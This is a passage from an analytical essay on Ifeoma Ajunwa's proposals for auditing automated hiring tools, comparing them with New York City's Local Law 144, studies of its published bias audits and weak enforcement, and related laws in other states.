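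The larger problem is that few applicants have a union to bargain for them, since only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. Applicants are also not yet employees, which is partly why the National Labor Relations Board held in its 1989 *Star Tribune* decision that a newspaper did not have to bargain with its union over drug tests for applicants. A union would have a better chance of getting an employer to bargain over hiring if it could show that discriminatory hiring affects its current members' working conditions.

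Ajunwa acknowledges that unions rarely bargain over hiring criteria and tend to put current members first. She suggests that fair hiring could help unions as their membership falls, and that law schools should teach future union leaders about technology. Both ideas would take years to help anyone, and neither would help applicants to companies without a union. Collective bargaining could improve hiring in some workplaces, but it can't replace a legal duty to audit.

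### Cost, privacy and self-incrimination

Ajunwa expects employers to object mainly to the cost. She replies that antidiscrimination law does not exist to maximize profits, and that audits only spell out the duty of care. The second reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that duty. She also says that self-audits should add no economic burden if the software already retains the right data and can easily produce it. But redesigning the software and paying for auditors' time would cost money, and she estimates neither expense. She claims that bargaining would add no expense because employers must bargain anyway, but companies without a union have no such obligation.

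To protect applicants' privacy, Ajunwa would prohibit vendors from selling data obtained through audits, require records to be deleted after a set period, and impose steep penalties on anyone who resold them or used them for purposes the applicants had not agreed to. She thinks that anonymizing and aggregating data would "easily" resolve the conflict between keeping records and letting applicants control them. This is mostly right for selection rates, since an auditor needs only totals for each group. But it doesn't work for some of the other things she wants audits to do, such as identifying rejected candidates who became excellent employees elsewhere, because an auditor can't follow a person's career with anonymous totals. The deletion date also matters, since a lawsuit as long as Mobley's could outlast the records.

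Ajunwa's reply is least developed on self-incrimination, the risk that an employer's own audit will help someone sue it. She says that early warning would let employers fix problems and avoid expensive lawsuits, but a correction does not erase the harm to people the software has already rejected. Some scholars have considered a safe harbor, which would shield employers from discrimination claims if they audit themselves, and Ajunwa leaves that question to them. A broad safe harbor would undercut her plan, because she wants audits to give plaintiffs evidence. Without one, employers would have a reason to define each audit as narrowly as the rules allowed.

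### *The Quantified Worker* and after

In *The Quantified Worker* (2023), Ajunwa makes hiring audits part of a broader argument that employers increasingly treat people as collections of data, using tools that range from personality tests to wristbands that track sleep. She again calls for mandatory audits and a legal claim of discrimination per se, and adds a worker's bill of rights that would limit surveillance and the use of workers' data. In the article, unions mainly restrict what employers do with data. In the book, they could use workers' own data to press for better pay and conditions, which would help people who already have jobs more than applicants.

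Ajunwa's book keeps the idea of a private certifier. Its last chapter proposes external audits by a third party similar to LEED, according to *Book Review*, by the librarian Kwan. Ajunwa calls her overall approach "concurrent regulation", meaning that government rules and industry's own rules should operate side by side.

By January 2023, a few months before the book appeared, Ajunwa had changed her mind about internal audits. She testified to the EEOC that month that they "are not enough" and that it should require external ones. The agency could conduct these itself or certify private auditors. The second option improves on her 2021 scheme, because an auditor that passed every paying client would risk losing its certification. She also urged the EEOC to build its own auditing software, which it could offer to employers or use in investigations.

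In later interviews, she has proposed other ways to require audits. She told Justin Hendrix in *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker* (2023) that the country needs a comprehensive federal law on automated hiring, but that the FTC could act sooner by requiring audits before vendors sell their systems. She reasons that the FTC polices misleading advertising, and some vendors promise that their software will reduce bias. In *What’s the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, a podcast interview about the book, she proposed allowing employers to automate hiring only if they audit it. She wants the software built to be audited, so that it keeps records even of the people it rejects immediately.

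Kumar (2024), in *Ajunwa's The Quantified Worker*, agrees that workers need such protections but doubts that governments and companies have the political will to provide them. Ajunwa's 2023 proposals are particularly vulnerable to a lack of political will because they rely more on federal agencies.

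## What has New York City's audit law shown?

In February 2020, while Ajunwa was writing her article, members of the New York City Council introduced a bill to regulate automated hiring tools. It would have banned selling a tool in the city unless it had had a bias audit in the past year. Employers would also have had to tell applicants when they used one, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) reported. The audit would have assessed whether the tool was likely to comply with the city's employment discrimination law, which protects characteristics beyond race and gender, including age, disability, caregiver status and immigration status. Ajunwa called the bill similar to the regime she was proposing, but noted that it had no connection to federal discrimination law and would apply only in New York.

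Some civil rights groups thought the bill could backfire. The civic technology group BetaNYC (2020) and ten other organizations argued in a letter to the bill's lead sponsor that an audit before sale could not establish that a tool was lawful. Disparate impact depends on who applies for a particular job, and measuring it requires data from employers. They also feared that companies could comply with a superficial internal audit, and pointed out that the bill had no penalty for selling or using a tool found to be biased. In a February 2021 letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), another 20 groups asked the council to protect disabled applicants.

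The council passed a very different version in November 2021, which became law without the mayor's signature. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) binds employers and employment agencies instead of vendors, and it requires an independent auditor. But the audit only has to cover sex and race or ethnicity, the categories in federal workforce reports. The council dropped age and disability, so an employer could comply without learning anything about the kind of age discrimination that Mobley alleges against Workday.

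The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed it further in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore needs no audit. The tool must also make a prediction or classification using inputs or weights that a computer at least partly chose. The form that blocked the mother in Ajunwa's example makes no prediction or classification. She also would not count as a candidate, because the rule defines a candidate as someone who has submitted the required information in the required format.

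Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit on their websites, with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group. They must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool and tell them how to request an alternative selection process, though they don't have to offer one. The fine for using an unaudited tool is at most $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so 30 days of use could cost up to $44,000. Failing to notify applicants carries separate penalties.

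The law sets no minimum ratio. In one of the department's examples, an employer's tool scores applicants for "culture fit". 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be liable under other discrimination laws.

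The law resembles Ajunwa's scheme mainly in requiring outside audits:

| | Ajunwa's scheme | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audits | Regular audits by large employers | Not required |
| External audits | Periodic audits by an agency or private certifier | Annual audit by an independent auditor |
| Data retention | Records of everyone screened out, including people who never finish applying | No minimum period; employers disclose their own retention policy |
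| Demographic data | Applicants must state age, race and gender | No duty to collect it; audits report how many people are in unknown categories |
| Certification | Fair Automated Hiring Mark for employers that pass | None, and no passing score |
| Unions | Bargain over hiring criteria and data | No role |

### How an accurate audit can miss a disparity

When a tool selects applicants, the auditor compares each group's selection rate. When it only scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides each group's share by the highest share.

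Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 25 top scorers, of whom 20 are men and 5 are women. The selection rates are 20 percent for men and 5 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25. The auditor calculated the published ratio correctly, but the law requires a comparison of the shares of men and women who score above the median, not the shares who are interviewed.

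Employers also set different cutoffs for the same tool. The NYCLU, the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the example of one employer that interviews anyone who scores over five and another that considers only scores of nine or above. An auditor may calculate ratios at the cutoff an employer actually uses, but the rule doesn't require it.

The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, and the rule sets no minimum for its share of the pool. In a pool of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, for example, one employer might supply 100 of each. If the tool selects half of that employer's men and a quarter of its women, the employer's own ratio is 0.5. If the tool selects half of everyone else, the pooled ratio is 0.99, and the employer can post that as its own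 result.

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how auditors have used this freedom. The researchers searched for every audit published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Some of them work for the ACLU, which campaigns on the subject, but the team released its data and code for others to check. Different employers had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical results, and the researchers thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington were all reporting some of the same underlying analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

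Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and about 16 percent of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would tend to give every group a similar rate regardless of how the real tool behaved.

Missing demographic data was much more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, for a ratio of 1.0, but also assesses 50 people of unknown race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 33 percent and the ratio 0.67. If it selected them all instead,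 the rate would be 67 percent and the ratio 1.33.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the published audits that reported how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Ajunwa's mandatory tear-off sheet would remove most of this uncertainty if applicants answered truthfully.

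An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that this exception leaves out some of the people the law is meant to protect, such as Native Americans, and should be removed. They work for a company that sells auditing software. The auditor must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves, though they may not learn much from it if the group has only a few people.

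The same company suspects, from the demographics in some audits, that none of their data came from New York. It wants auditors to use only local data from the previous 12 months. It also wants regulators to re-examine a random sample of systems in depth, because auditors currently depend on what their clients give them. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) attribute such problems to the rules, which largely leave auditors to decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

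### Few employers have published anything

An early study, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), found that fewer than 5 percent of the employers in its sample had posted an audit. Its 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Consumer Reports, one of the organizations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

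The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the city's narrow definition. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law, an ambiguity the researchers called "null compliance".

In their larger search, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They had found 25 reports for 2023 but could locate 2024 counterparts for only 13 of them, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the previous year's results were unavailable to anyone who had not saved a copy.

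At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of these audits. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In the 13 distinct reports from the earlier study, Wright and colleagues found that 96 percent of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent.

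Some low ratios will also occur by chance. In the department's example of an audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 53 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. It may also be too low for hiring software as a whole, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. An employer might prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to giving rejected applicants statistics to use in court.

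### The city's enforcement

An employer that made this calculation ran little risk of a fine in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it ineffective in a report published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

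These were potential violations, and the total does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample, so their firm has an interest in how strictly the city interprets the law. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The comparison therefore shows how closely the department checked employers that had made some effort to comply, but does not cover employers that had posted no audit.

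The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better routing would help, but complaints would still be a poor way to find employers that ignore the audit requirement. Many applicants don't know that software screened them, and an employer that ignores the audit requirement may well ignore the duty to notify them too.

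In its reply, the department blamed limited resources and denied there was evidence of widespread noncompliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and make more use of the city's technical experts. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violators without them. These refusals matter more than the promised changes in the case of employers that have published nothing.

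In 2026, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to companies, the law firm WilmerHale describes the department's new research and analytics division and expects more aggressive investigations. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though most of its advice concerns prices, subscriptions and other consumer matters. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

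With stricter enforcement, the department could get more employers to publish audits and could pursue those that omit required facts. In 86 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. But enforcement cannot fix the problems with the median and pooled data, because both can occur even when an employer complies with the rules. The department could fix them by amending its own rule. A minimum ratio, or a duty to correct a biased tool, would probably need a new law.

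### Parts of the scheme in other laws

California's four-year retention rule is close to what Ajunwa proposed for hiring data. The state's regulations do not require audits, but a plaintiff could seek the stored data and have an expert calculate the ratios.

Illinois has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, employers there commit a civil rights violation if they use AI that has a discriminatory effect, use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, or use AI in employment decisions without notice. The zip code ban resembles Ajunwa's discrimination per se proposal, but it names a specific proxy, which avoids the difficulty of deciding which proxies are egregious. The state has not settled how employers must give notice. It published draft rules but had postponed them as of June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

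Connecticut drew on New York's law in writing its own, which takes effect in October 2027, but left out the audits. Employers will have to tell applicants what a tool is for, what data it analyzes and where the data comes from. Connecticut's law covers any tool whose output is a substantial factor in a decision, so an employer could not avoid it just by giving a recruiter's rating equal weight. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to audit voluntarily.

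Colorado's postponed law, as passed in 2024, came closest to the internal audits Ajunwa wanted. It would have required most employers using AI for hiring to assess each system at least once a year, including for its risk of discrimination, and to keep the assessments for at least three years.

Congress has not passed any version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The 2019 bill would have had the FTC require large companies to assess their automated systems for bias. Ajunwa thought the bill fit her audit proposals, but she criticized it for lacking record-keeping rules and anything like her certification mark, which would give employers a stake in the process. Representative Yvette Clarke, who sponsored the 2019 House bill, introduced a new version in 2023. It would require companies to keep records of their assessments until three years after they stop using a system. This answers only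 part of Ajunwa's objection about records, because an employer could keep a complete file on its assessment and still have no record of the people who never managed to finish an application.
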